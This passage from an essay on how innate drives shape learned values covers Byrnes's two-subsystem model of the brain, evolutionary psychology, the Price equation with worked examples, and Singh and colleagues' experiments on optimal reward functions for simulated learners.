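Innate rules don't always affect learned behavior so easily. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) compares the salt result with an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who let hungry rats press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later, when the rats were thirsty but not hungry and the lever and chain were disconnected, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. Apparently a rat has to find out for itself that sugar-water is especially good when it is thirsty.

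To explain the difference, Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem sends two kinds of prediction to the Steering Subsystem. The first is a general estimate, based on past experience, of how well things are going. The second is more specific, such as a prediction that something salty is about to arrive, and innate circuits can respond to it according to the body's current needs. On this account, the salt-starved rats' general estimate was still negative, but their prediction of salt now triggered an innate positive response.

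Byrnes suggests that specific predictions fade within seconds, while the general estimate can extend back through many steps. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser, open a flap and drink. Balleine's results support this explanation. Rats that had learned to press for food when hungry kept pressing eagerly when they were full, but didn't open the flap. The flap was closer to the food, so a specific prediction could affect their behavior there. The flap may also have smelled of food, but later work by the same group confirmed that direct experience matters more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

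This considerably limits what the salt experiment can show about human values. People spend years on things like degrees and gardens, and most of what they care about is more than eight seconds away. If Byrnes is right about timing, people's current bodily needs directly affect mainly their immediate goals, and innate drives affect more distant goals mainly through the experiences from which people have learned what is good.

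The brain mechanism is also less clear than the behavior. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and salt deficiency together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a measure of how far the body is from its proper balance to an ordinary reinforcement learning model. This is enough to reproduce how taste and bodily state interact, although the brain circuits that produce the responses may work differently from the model.

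### Evidence that the brain divides this way

None of these experiments requires that 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes supports that larger claim with several kinds of evidence, and gives the most weight to how well the hypothesis has helped to explain other facts about the brain. This is hard for others to check, but the more specific evidence is easier to assess.

If the cortex is useless at first, something else must produce the useful things newborns do. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson (1991), who concluded that structures below the cortex are mainly responsible for newborn movement and perception. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. In their view, researchers who study infants have often attributed to the cortex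 what the brainstem does.

Even simple behavior in newborns can be hard to interpret. Two widely respected books say that a newborn will copy an adult who sticks out a tongue. But newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just do it when something interests them. The newborn evidence supports Byrnes on the control of movement, but it is less informative about whether the cortex already contains useful information that it cannot yet express.

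Another argument for learning from scratch is that the areas of the cortex have much the same structure, even though they handle tasks as different as vision, hearing, language and planning. Byrnes infers that they run roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs, with local adjustments, and cannot see how such a uniform cortex could do so many jobs without learning them. But similar patches of cortex could start with different patterns of connection, just as identical memory chips can leave the factory with different programs on them. Uniformity therefore makes learning from scratch more plausible but does not rule out innate content.

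Byrnes gives a stronger reason, based on how some brain regions mix their inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons, and each combines a few incoming signals. Byrnes thinks the exact combinations are random at a small scale. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the corresponding cells of their mushroom bodies connect. If every individual scrambles its inputs differently, genes cannot specify what the next layer of cells should do with them, so that layer has to learn. The argument is persuasive for the cerebellum and the mushroom body but weaker for the cortex, where researchers have more reason to doubt that the mixing is random.

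This view is also consistent with Zador's examples of innate skill. A colt's early walking could depend mainly on circuits in the brainstem, which Byrnes never claimed were blank. Byrnes complains that Zador discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ greatly in how much of each is innate.

### Where the cell types are

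The most recent evidence comes from *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), which sorted brain cells by which genes were active in them and mapped where each type occurred. Of 12 main brain regions, the midbrain had the greatest diversity of cell types, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. These four regions, the hypothalamus and the three parts of the brainstem, are the core of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. The result was a surprise because neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be the most complicated part, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types of cell.

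Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the two subsystems to explain the pattern. A learning region can grow by adding more copies of the same few kinds of cell, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without redesigning it. This could help explain how the human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years. A steering region does hundreds of unrelated jobs, and each may need its own specialized cells. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

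This is good evidence that genes specify a lot of detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't show that most of this detail has to do with reward. Breathing, swallowing and temperature control would need plenty of specialized cells even if an animal learned all its preferences in some other way. The evidence also doesn't show that the cortex starts without useful connections, since cells of the same type can connect in different ways. The paper isn't fully independent support, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing.

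### Is the cortex really untrained?

The most detailed objections to learning from scratch come from a reader who knows the development of the cortex well, in the comments on Byrnes's essay. The reader asks why selection would leave the cortex untrained when a head start would help. Objects have had edges for as long as animals have had eyes, so it would make sense for animals to be born with neurons that detect edges.

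Some evidence supports this. Many sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, in which neighboring neurons respond to similar things, and these maps look alike in species whose lineages separated as much as 64 million years ago. Neurons in an animal's visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles even if experimenters have kept its eyelids closed from birth. The reader adds that connections between layers of the cortex are not random, and cites work on neurons descended from the same parent cell as a further sign that genes influence the initial wiring.

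Byrnes answers the eyelid experiments by asking whether the result would hold without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal first opens its eyes. Byrnes suggests that the cortex may learn from these waves as it would from real images. The reader replies that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. That supports Byrnes, since it suggests that the cortex needs some input to develop normally. It also means that the cortex can be useful the first time an animal sees, because it has already trained on signals from the animal's own body. Byrnes concedes that "useless at birth" is an oversimplification, because learning may begin in the womb.

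The disagreement is by now partly over what counts as learning from scratch. The reader notes that an innate learning rule could, in principle, set every connection to its adult value in its first step. Such a brain would count as learning from scratch under Byrnes's definition, although it would have learned nothing from experience. Brains also grow and prune connections while they learn, so there may be no point at which construction ends and training begins. The reader still accepts that a program that learned from scratch might end up working much like an adult brain.

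This argument matters much less for values than its length implies, because an innate ability to detect edges is not an innate preference, and a child born with it still has to learn who its friends are. Innate preferences in the cortex would be a bigger problem for Byrnes's account. One commenter raises this possibility for curiosity, which might arise from the way the cortex is organized. Byrnes replies that when a specific connection between cortex and brainstem affects reward, the choice of which side to credit is somewhat arbitrary, though Byrnes usually credits the brainstem. The boundary between the subsystems is therefore less sharp than the 90 percent figure implies.

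### Loyalty and status

The hardest cases for this view are social. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His shame would come largely from innate circuits, but those circuits contain no concept of a scientist. Something has to connect the learned situation to the innate response. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's general solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, probably located mostly in the striatum and nearby areas. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem. Whenever the innate signal occurs, the circuit strengthens the inputs that helped predict it and weakens the rest. Eventually a thought can set off the prediction by itself, and the innate circuits can respond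 to the prediction. The genome doesn't need to specify where any concept is, because the Thought Assessor finds the relevant neurons by learning. The specific predictions in the salt experiment are of this kind, and Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict those moments from increasingly complicated cues. Years later, the same person laughs at an awkward silence or a joke about taxes, which no innate circuit could recognize. Researchers have found circuits involved in laughter by tickling rats, but that doesn't confirm the rest of the proposal.

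The innate regions also seem to play a part in social feelings. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals reunite. Chen and Macosko cite human patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases show that activity there can produce a social emotion, but they don't show what normally sets it off.

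This view does not explain where the original signal for loyalty or the wish for status comes from. A Thought Assessor can extend an innate response to new situations, but some innate circuit must first produce that response, using only what it can detect. A circuit for laughter might need to detect only touch and signs of danger. Status is harder to detect, because a colleague may show respect only by pausing slightly longer before disagreeing. Loyalty can mean staying silent while other people criticize a friend, and silence looks and sounds the same whatever the reason for it.

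Byrnes has been working on this problem since 2019, according to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The 2026 version of that paper sketches an answer that combines simple visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and change how fast other regions learn. Byrnes says the examples in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* are meant to show what to look for and are not complete or accurate accounts. Marblestone thinks that testing such ideas properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

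The theory is therefore much better supported for wanting salt than for valuing friendship. Innate drives can clearly shape learned wants, but nobody has yet shown how an innate social signal leads to a value like loyalty. Without that, it is hard to say how precisely selection could adjust such a value, or how many other values would change with it.

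## The view that learning is how some adaptations develop

Geoffrey Miller thinks biologists can ask whether selection shaped a value like loyalty without first finding the circuit behind it. Darwin, for example, explained the beaks of finches without knowing about genes. Miller works in the tradition of evolutionary psychology that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby helped to found. That tradition builds on the gene-centred view of evolution, which George Williams set out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) and Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). On this view, a gene variant can spread through its effects on learning just as it can through its effects on growth or reflexes.

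### Selection by effects

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe how a more sensitive retina spreads because animals that have it see predators sooner. A mutation that makes animals remember a fright a little longer could spread for the same reason, if they learn faster which waterholes have lions. Each animal would still have to learn its fear of a particular waterhole.

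Tooby and Cosmides (2015) conclude in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that selection acts on the circuits that link information to behavior, because whether a behavior helps an animal depends on the situation. Running helps an animal that is heading away from a lion, for example, but not one heading towards it. A learning mechanism is one of these circuits, and it links behavior to what has happened to the animal over months or years as well as to what is in front of it now.

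Learning and selection are therefore compatible explanations. Before Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted meat, they salivated at meat without having learned to, and they had some mechanism for working out what predicts what. If they had learned that mechanism, they must have used an earlier one, and the first mechanism in the series must have been unlearned. Dogs with a different mechanism would have behaved differently after the same training.

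This reasoning seems sound, but Turner, Pope and Byrnes don't dispute it, since they all accept that the learning rules and the rewards are innate. Tooby and Cosmides disagree with them about how many learning mechanisms there are and how specialized each one is. Their best example is how people learn who their close relatives are. People can't see genetic relatedness, but in ancestral groups, a baby that a child saw their own mother nursing was probably a sibling, and so was another child who shared their home for years. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found that both cues predicted how disgusted people were by the idea of sex with a sibling and how much they would do to help that sibling. Once the researchers controlled for years of living together, people's conscious beliefs about who their siblings were did not predict the disgust.

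A person's devotion to a particular brother is learned, and it depends on cues that once correlated with shared genes. Tooby and Cosmides add that the mechanism behind this learning has nothing in common with ordinary conditioning. That claim goes further than the evidence, because a general learner with an innate response to the sight of its mother nursing a baby might produce the same results. Byrnes could easily accept that account.

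### Miller's reply to Turner

Turner argued that genes cannot connect a circuit to the concept of death, because they would have to scan the brain to find that concept. Miller replied in 2022 that genes never need to scan anything. Gene variants build slightly different brains, and the variants that build better-working brains become more common. Genes cannot scan a finished spine, heart or retina either, so if scanning were necessary, Miller says, selection could not have shaped any of those organs.

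In the discussion that followed, Miller gave the example of jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind. He said that, in terms of function, these eyes embody a fear of death, although a spider needs no concept of death to benefit from them. He also accused his opponents of making what Dawkins called an argument from failure of imagination. Nobody fully understands how thousands of genes and regulatory elements interact to build a finger, but this doesn't lead anyone to doubt that genes can build fingers.

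The comparison with hearts and spines is a good reply to the claim that selection cannot influence learned values at all. It is a much weaker reply to Turner, who was asking how a particular connection could form during one person's life. Genes can rely on the layout of a retina but, in Turner's view, not on where the concept of death will form. One commenter remarked that Miller had answered a claim about development with a claim about evolution. The example of the spider's eyes has a similar problem, because an animal can be well equipped to avoid death without caring about death the way a person does.

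### Information left to the environment

The genome is far too small to list the connections in a human cortex, but Miller's other main argument is that genes need not specify anything that the world reliably supplies. Every child grows up among objects that fall when dropped and don't pass through one another, so a brain can come to understand objects without having that knowledge encoded in its DNA. Tooby and Cosmides compare the fertilized egg and its genes to a computer's BIOS, the small built-in program that starts the machine and loads everything else. They argue that evolution stores the information for building an organism partly in the genes and partly in the environment.

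An older thought experiment of theirs shows how this could happen. On a pool table, three of the cushions wobble unpredictably and the fourth is firm. In each generation, genes set the direction of a shot, and the shots that sink the ball get copied. Before long, nearly all the shots bounce off the firm cushion. Successful play now depends on that cushion, even though nobody designed it for this purpose and the genes contain no description of it.

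Selection can also favor different responses to different surroundings. Cosmides and Tooby describe the arrowleaf plant, which grows wide leaves in water and narrow ones on dry land, even from genetically identical seeds. Other features of its surroundings, such as the sound of someone reading aloud, don't affect its leaves, because the plant's evolved design determines which features matter.

Much the same could be true of values. Nearly every ancestral infant who survived had someone who fed it, usually its mother. A genetic variant that made infants pay more attention to whoever fed them could therefore strengthen their attachment to their mothers without specifying what any particular mother looked like. The infant would learn her face by looking at it. This partly answers the argument from genome size, because a few genes could produce a very detailed attachment.

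Natural selection can adapt learning only to conditions that stayed the same over many generations. There have always been other people to befriend, so selection could favor a readiness to make friends. But which strangers would make good friends differed for everyone, so each person had to learn this from experience. The argument therefore works better for broad kinds of value, such as attachment to caregivers, than for more specific ones.

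Miller also questions whether "learning" is the right word for this kind of development. Lungs grow properly only in air with the right gases at the right pressures, but nobody says that lungs learn their structure from the air. The comparison is perhaps fair for the basic layout of the visual system, but it fits values less well. Two children raised in different towns will grow much the same lungs, but they may well love different people and support different football clubs.

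### The Price equation

Biologists have a precise way to separate what selection does from what happens between parent and child. George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later took up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

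Here $z$ is any trait one can measure as a number, such as the length of an antler or the strength of a liking, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, $w$, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term on the right, the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term measures everything that changes in transmission. In it, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and $\mathrm{E}$ means an average over all parents.

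If offspring have the same value of the trait as their parents, the second term is zero. That leaves the simplest form of the equation, which also appears in *The Price Equation Program*:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Price showed that this covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. Selection therefore changes the average only when individuals differ in the trait, so that the variance isn't zero, and fitness tends to rise or fall with the trait, so that the slope isn't zero.

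### A variant that strengthens a reward

Suppose a gene variant in an asexual population makes the taste of a nutritious fruit more rewarding. Carriers are more likely to learn to prefer the fruit, and to learn where it grows and when it ripens. Because they eat better, they leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that the others leave. At the start, 10 percent of the population carries the variant.

Let $z$ be 1 for an individual with the variant and 0 for one without it, the same scoring that *The general version of Hamilton's rule* uses for a single gene. The average of $z$ is then the share of carriers. Average fitness is $0.1 \times 1.1 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.01$, so a carrier's relative fitness is $1.1/1.01$, or about 1.089. The covariance is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the two averages:

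$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = 0.1 \times 1.089 - 1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.009$$

Offspring inherit the variant unchanged, so the second term is zero, and the share of carriers rises from 10 percent to about 10.9 percent in one generation.

To see what happens later, it is easier to follow the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. It starts at 1 to 9 and has to reach 9 to 1 for carriers to make up 90 percent, so it must grow 81-fold. This takes

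$$\frac{\ln 81}{\ln 1.1} \approx 46.1$$

generations, and the variant passes 90 percent in the 47th.

Suppose 80 percent of carriers learn to prefer the fruit, compared with 30 percent of non-carriers, who get the ordinary reward from its taste. The learned preference then becomes more common as the variant spreads.

| Generation | Carriers of the variant | Adults who have learned to prefer the fruit |
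|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| 24 | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| 47 | 90.7% | 75.4% |

After 47 generations, the preference has more than doubled in frequency, although every individual who has it learned it from scratch. Nothing in the learner represents fitness. Its reward depends on taste, and it predicts where to find fruit. Finding the number 1.1 would require counting offspring across the whole population.

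At twenty years per generation, the 47 generations would take less than a thousand years. But a 10 percent advantage is very large. With a 1 percent advantage, the same change would take 442 generations, or nearly 9,000 years. The calculation also leaves out chance. A variant that began as a single copy would probably disappear within a few generations, even with a 10 percent advantage.

The equation's second term helps assess the objection that nobody inherits what a parent has learned. Suppose that no one carries the variant, and half the adults prefer the fruit only because they happened to find a tree when young. Those adults still leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that the others leave. Let $z$ now stand for the preference. The selection term is about +0.024, because adults with the preference leave more offspring. But their children are no more likely than other children to find a tree,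 so half of the next generation still has the preference. The transmission term is therefore about −0.024, and the average of $z$ does not change.

The objection therefore holds for preferences that differ between individuals only by luck. It fails when genetic differences make some individuals more likely than others to learn a preference, because those individuals' children are then more likely to learn it too.

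### Pope and Turner's answer

The fruit example assumes that a suitable variant exists, and the Price equation cannot be used to find out whether one does. Gardner stresses that the equation defines selection and does not predict what will evolve. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. But a manager also needs to know which players can score, and the equation provides no comparable information about which variants are available.

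Pope and Turner are interested in something like the manager's problem. Turner agrees that evolution has produced people who tend to fear death when it seems likely and to care more about their own group, but he claims that genes have no direct access to a concept such as death. Pope compares this limit to the way chemistry restricts what can happen inside a cell. Cells do work, but a biologist who knows some chemistry can rule out many accounts of how they work.

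Tooby and Cosmides themselves give a good example of such a limit. Human ancestors spent millions of years surrounded by cellulose, the sugar-based material in wood and leaves. Anyone who could digest it would hardly ever have starved, yet humans never evolved the enzymes to do so. But some populations that kept livestock quickly evolved to digest milk as adults, because this required only a small change to an ability that all infants already have.

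Limits of this kind affect both parts of the Price equation. If no mutation can produce a certain trait, nobody has it, so its variance is zero and selection cannot favor it, however useful it would be. If a mutation can produce the trait only along with others, $w$ includes the effects of all of them on fitness. The fruit variant could spread easily because taste receptors send their signals along fixed routes, so a small genetic change could alter the reward for one taste. A variant that made people care more about their unborn great-grandchildren might raise fitness just as much, but there is no comparable signal for it to strengthen.

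Miller doubts that the details of brain development have greatly restricted the evolution of behavior, because animals of all kinds respond appropriately to predators, mates, offspring and kin. Turner questions whether anyone would notice such restrictions. He imagines frogs that learn to recognize a deadly undercurrent which has no distinctive look, sound or feel. Selection might be unable to make them fear the undercurrent itself, and at most might make them avoid the kinds of water where it tends to occur. A biologist studying these frogs would record their many good responses to other dangers, but would probably never think to record that they don't fear the undercurrent.

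Turner admits that he made the frogs up, but he is right that successes are easier to see than failures. A fairer test would be to list things that mattered to ancestral fitness but had no reliable sensory sign, and check whether animals respond to them. Relatedness comes close, since nobody can see it directly and people do respond to it. But they seem to use cues such as a shared childhood home, which fits Turner's view at least as well as Miller's.

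### What a trait is for and how it develops

Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations, of what a trait is for, and proximate explanations, of how it works or develops. Cosmides and Tooby insist that the two are compatible. For example, a songbird sings in spring both because singing attracted mates for its ancestors and because it learned the song from a tutor.

Much of the disagreement between Miller and Turner comes from using "code for" in two senses. Miller says that genes can code for a fear of death, meaning that selection has favored genes whose bearers fear and avoid deadly things. Turner says they can't, because he means that no genetic instruction connects a fear circuit to the neurons that will later represent the concept of death. Both claims could easily be true, and towards the end of their exchange Miller said that they seemed to agree on most points.

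Byrnes and Miller also use the word "value" differently. Byrnes lists things a person might like, such as a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbor called Dani, and says there could be 5,000 more. There are not 5,000 genes for liking them, although there are probably genes that affect taste and the sense of beauty. Byrnes would call these likings desires, and complains that Pope and Turner call them values. Miller mostly means broader traits, such as religiousness and political outlook, for which he also relies on twin studies. Genes could influence how religious people are without determining which chapel they like.

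Some disagreement remains. Tooby and Cosmides think that humans have innate concepts of a cheater, a free-rider, an enemy and "my child", and perhaps thousands of others. They argue that a program good at choosing food would be very bad at choosing a mate, so selection should have produced many specialized programs. Byrnes could accept the premise and answer that the specialization is mostly in the rewards, and that much the same kind of learning algorithm serves all of them. Turner doubts that genes can access such concepts. Tooby and Cosmides accept that theory alone cannot settle how specialized a learning mechanism is, and that researchers have to test each proposed mechanism separately.

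Proponents of this view must also show that selection favored a learned value because of that value's own effects, since many useful abilities are by-products. Children learn to speak without lessons, and Tooby and Cosmides think they do so with mechanisms that evolved for language. Reading depends partly on the same mechanisms, but it takes years of schooling and is far too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for it. Programming would not become an adaptation just because a programmer grew rich from it and had many children.

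On this view, a trait counts as an adaptation only if it fits an ancestral problem too well for chance and no other adaptation better explains it as a side effect. Bat sonar easily qualifies because it has many intricate features that suit it to catching insects in the dark, and it is useless for judging whether fruit is ripe. The case for the aversion to sex with siblings is also fairly strong, since the theory predicted which cues would matter before the researchers looked for them. Loyalty to friends is harder to judge. It may have evolved because loyal people gained better allies, or it may develop when a general learner who likes company spends years with the same few people.

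## Does the reward have to refer to fitness?

People can like company without knowing that it once helped their ancestors raise children. The objection treats this as a problem. Its second premise is that learning responds to reward and prediction error, neither of which measures fitness. Pope, Turner, Byrnes and Miller could all accept that premise, but they disagree about how much follows from it. Even if the premise is true, a learner with limited time, memory or foresight surprisingly often leaves at least as many descendants when its reward omits fitness as when its reward is fitness itself.

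### Something has to judge the outcomes

An animal that repeats whatever works needs a way to tell what worked. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning could steer evolution, because animals repeat movements that are pleasant and beneficial. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that pleasant and beneficial are different things. Animals had to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that helped them reproduce, because pleasure is not a property of sugar or warm ground. In their well-known 1987 computer model of Baldwin's idea, Hinton and Nowlan also skipped this step by deciding themselves when a simulated organism had found the right answer and could stop learning.

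Suppose a young bird learns which berries to eat, with taste as the reward. It may have learned to like that taste because a full stomach usually followed, in which case fullness was the reward for that earlier learning. If it also learned to like fullness, it must have done so through some other reward. The series has to start somewhere, so at least one reward cannot be learned.

Tooby and Cosmides used a similar regress to show that Pavlov's dogs must have had some unlearned mechanism for learning. Batali and Grundy's version adds that a learner also needs an unlearned standard of success. This argument doesn't establish how many standards there are or how specific they need to be, and a single innate judge would be enough. It also doesn't guarantee that the judge is any good, which depends on selection. An animal whose innate judge favors harmful actions will keep doing them, and will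 be less likely to pass on the genes that built the judge.

### Learning by prediction alone

The argument is less helpful for self-supervised learning. A brain that learns by prediction does have an unlearned rule for scoring its predictions, which compares each one with what happened. But events in the world determine which predictions are correct, and the same rule would suit a squirrel, a beaver or a person. Since the rule contains nothing about food, mates or danger, selection has much less to adjust in it than in a reward function.

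A learner that only predicts also has no reason to do anything. It might know exactly when lions come to drink and still have no preference about being there. If it acted only to reduce its prediction errors, it could stay in a dark, silent burrow until it starved. Its predictions can guide its actions only if something makes some predicted outcomes more attractive than others, and the regress argument then applies in full.

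Some experimenters have deliberately separated the two kinds of learning. *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, inspired by a 1994 experiment by Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, describes two populations of robots that evolved under selection for finding food. In one population, each robot's neural network also learned, during the robot's life, to predict what its sensors would register next. These robots were no better at finding food than robots with robust fixed strategies. This suggests that learning to predict the world better doesn't automatically lead to more food, though it was a single small test, and prediction might well help in a world that changes more.

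### The best reward for a given learner

If some reward function has to be innate, the obvious choice is one that rewards reproduction. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat this as an open question and search for the best reward function. They start with a learner with particular senses, memory, learning rule and lifespan, and list the reward functions it could have. For each one, they measure the learner's fitness over its lifetime in many different environments. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness.

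The following year, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the definition as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the learner and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn from the distribution $P$, $h$ is the full history of the learner's life in that environment with reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. The two expectations average over chance events within a life and over environments, and $\arg\max$ gives the reward function with the highest average fitness.

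The learner itself only ever tries to get more reward. $F$ enters the picture only when the search compares one reward function with another.

The candidates in $R_A$ include the fitness-based reward, which the learner receives exactly when its fitness increases. By definition, then, the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one. The important question is whether some other reward does better, and why.

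A fitness-based reward would be good enough for a learner that had full information, lived in a stable world, used a learning rule certain to find the best behavior, and lived so long that its early mistakes hardly mattered. No animal meets all these conditions. Many die before they have learned much, and even those that live longer have to survive the period when they are inexperienced.

### A box that has to be opened first

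A small example shows how a less accurate reward can produce more fitness. An animal lives for 100 steps beside a box of food. When the box is closed, the animal can open it or wait. When the box is open, the animal can eat, and the box then closes and refills. Opening and eating take one step each, and every meal adds one unit of fitness. The animal knows the immediate result of each action and chooses the one that brings the most reward in that step, without looking further ahead. It breaks ties at random.

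Suppose first that eating brings a reward of 1 and nothing else brings any, so that reward matches fitness perfectly. When the box is closed, opening and waiting both bring 0, and the animal opens the box only half the time. On average it takes

$$\frac{1}{1/2} + 1 = 3 \text{ steps}$$

to get a meal, two to open the box and one to eat. It eats about 33 meals in its life.

If the animal also gets a reward of 0.1 for opening the box, it opens the box at once, eats, and opens it again, so it gets a meal every two steps and eats 50 meals in its life. Opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself, so the new reward measures fitness less accurately than the old one, but it leads the animal to eat 50% more.

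The bonus helps because the animal is short-sighted. An animal that looked two steps ahead would see that opening the box leads to a meal, and would get its 50 meals without a bonus. The size of the bonus can also matter. Suppose there is a second box within reach, and food left in an open box spoils after one step, when the box closes and refills. If the reward is 2 for opening a box and 1 for eating, the animal opens the first box, opens the second instead of eating, then returns to the first, and so never eats. With a bonus of 0.1, it would always prefer eating to opening another box.

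A gene variant for the small bonus could spread quickly. If the number of offspring is proportional to the number of meals, carriers leave about 1.5 offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. In an asexual population like the one in the fruit example, carriers would rise from 10 to 90 percent of the population in 11 generations, compared with 47 for the fruit variant.

### Searching for rewards in a grid world

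Singh and his co-authors ran experiments of this kind with more capable learners. In two of them the learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward will follow from each action in each situation. The learner usually took the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried one at random. Its world was a grid of 36 squares, with barriers dividing it into four connected rooms.

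In the 2009 experiment, food was always available in one corner of the grid and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next but stayed the same within a life. Eating satisfied the simulated animal's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added one unit of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

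Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps. The reward could depend on whether the animal was hungry or thirsty, but not on where it was. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. In effect it punished thirst, although fitness counted only hunger. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward also punished thirst. Fitness had a fairly narrow peak at a thirst penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals were hardly ever thirsty but gained little fitness.

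A search that scored only freedom from hunger had therefore produced a second drive. The search could not have specified a liking for a particular corner, because the water moved from one life to the next, so each animal had to learn where to drink.

The 2010 paper replaced the food and water with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did in that period could immediately affect its fitness.

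In that version, the best reward function gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening even empty boxes mildly attractive. The animals spent the first half of their lives "playing" with the boxes, as Singh and colleagues put it, so when the food arrived they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. They also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, because the walk usually took less time than waiting for an open box to close. With the best fitness-based reward, animals mostly stayed near one box and waited. With some other reward functions, animals kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to stop and eat.

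Most of the fitness-based rewards in this comparison could include a small penalty for every step without food. The penalty encourages exploration by making actions that the animal has already tried look worse than untried ones. Fitness-based rewards without it did much worse. The exact numbers in a reward function can therefore matter because of how they affect exploration, apart from which events they favor.

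### Why a bird might need to be restless

The largest difference came from a third experiment, in which a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. There was one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird ate it, another worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. This bird learned what usually followed each action and used that to work out the best plan. But it considered only its current square and hunger, not where it had already looked.

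| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only, which matches fitness | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing things it has not done recently | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird typically got stuck after its first worm. It kept expecting food where it had found that worm, but the new worm was in another corridor. A bird that moved at random did much better because it kept moving.

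The best reward function included a second term, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The term is 0 for an action the bird has just taken, and approaches 1 for one it hasn't taken for a long time. It had nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The bird searched one corridor after another, and ate whenever it came across a worm.

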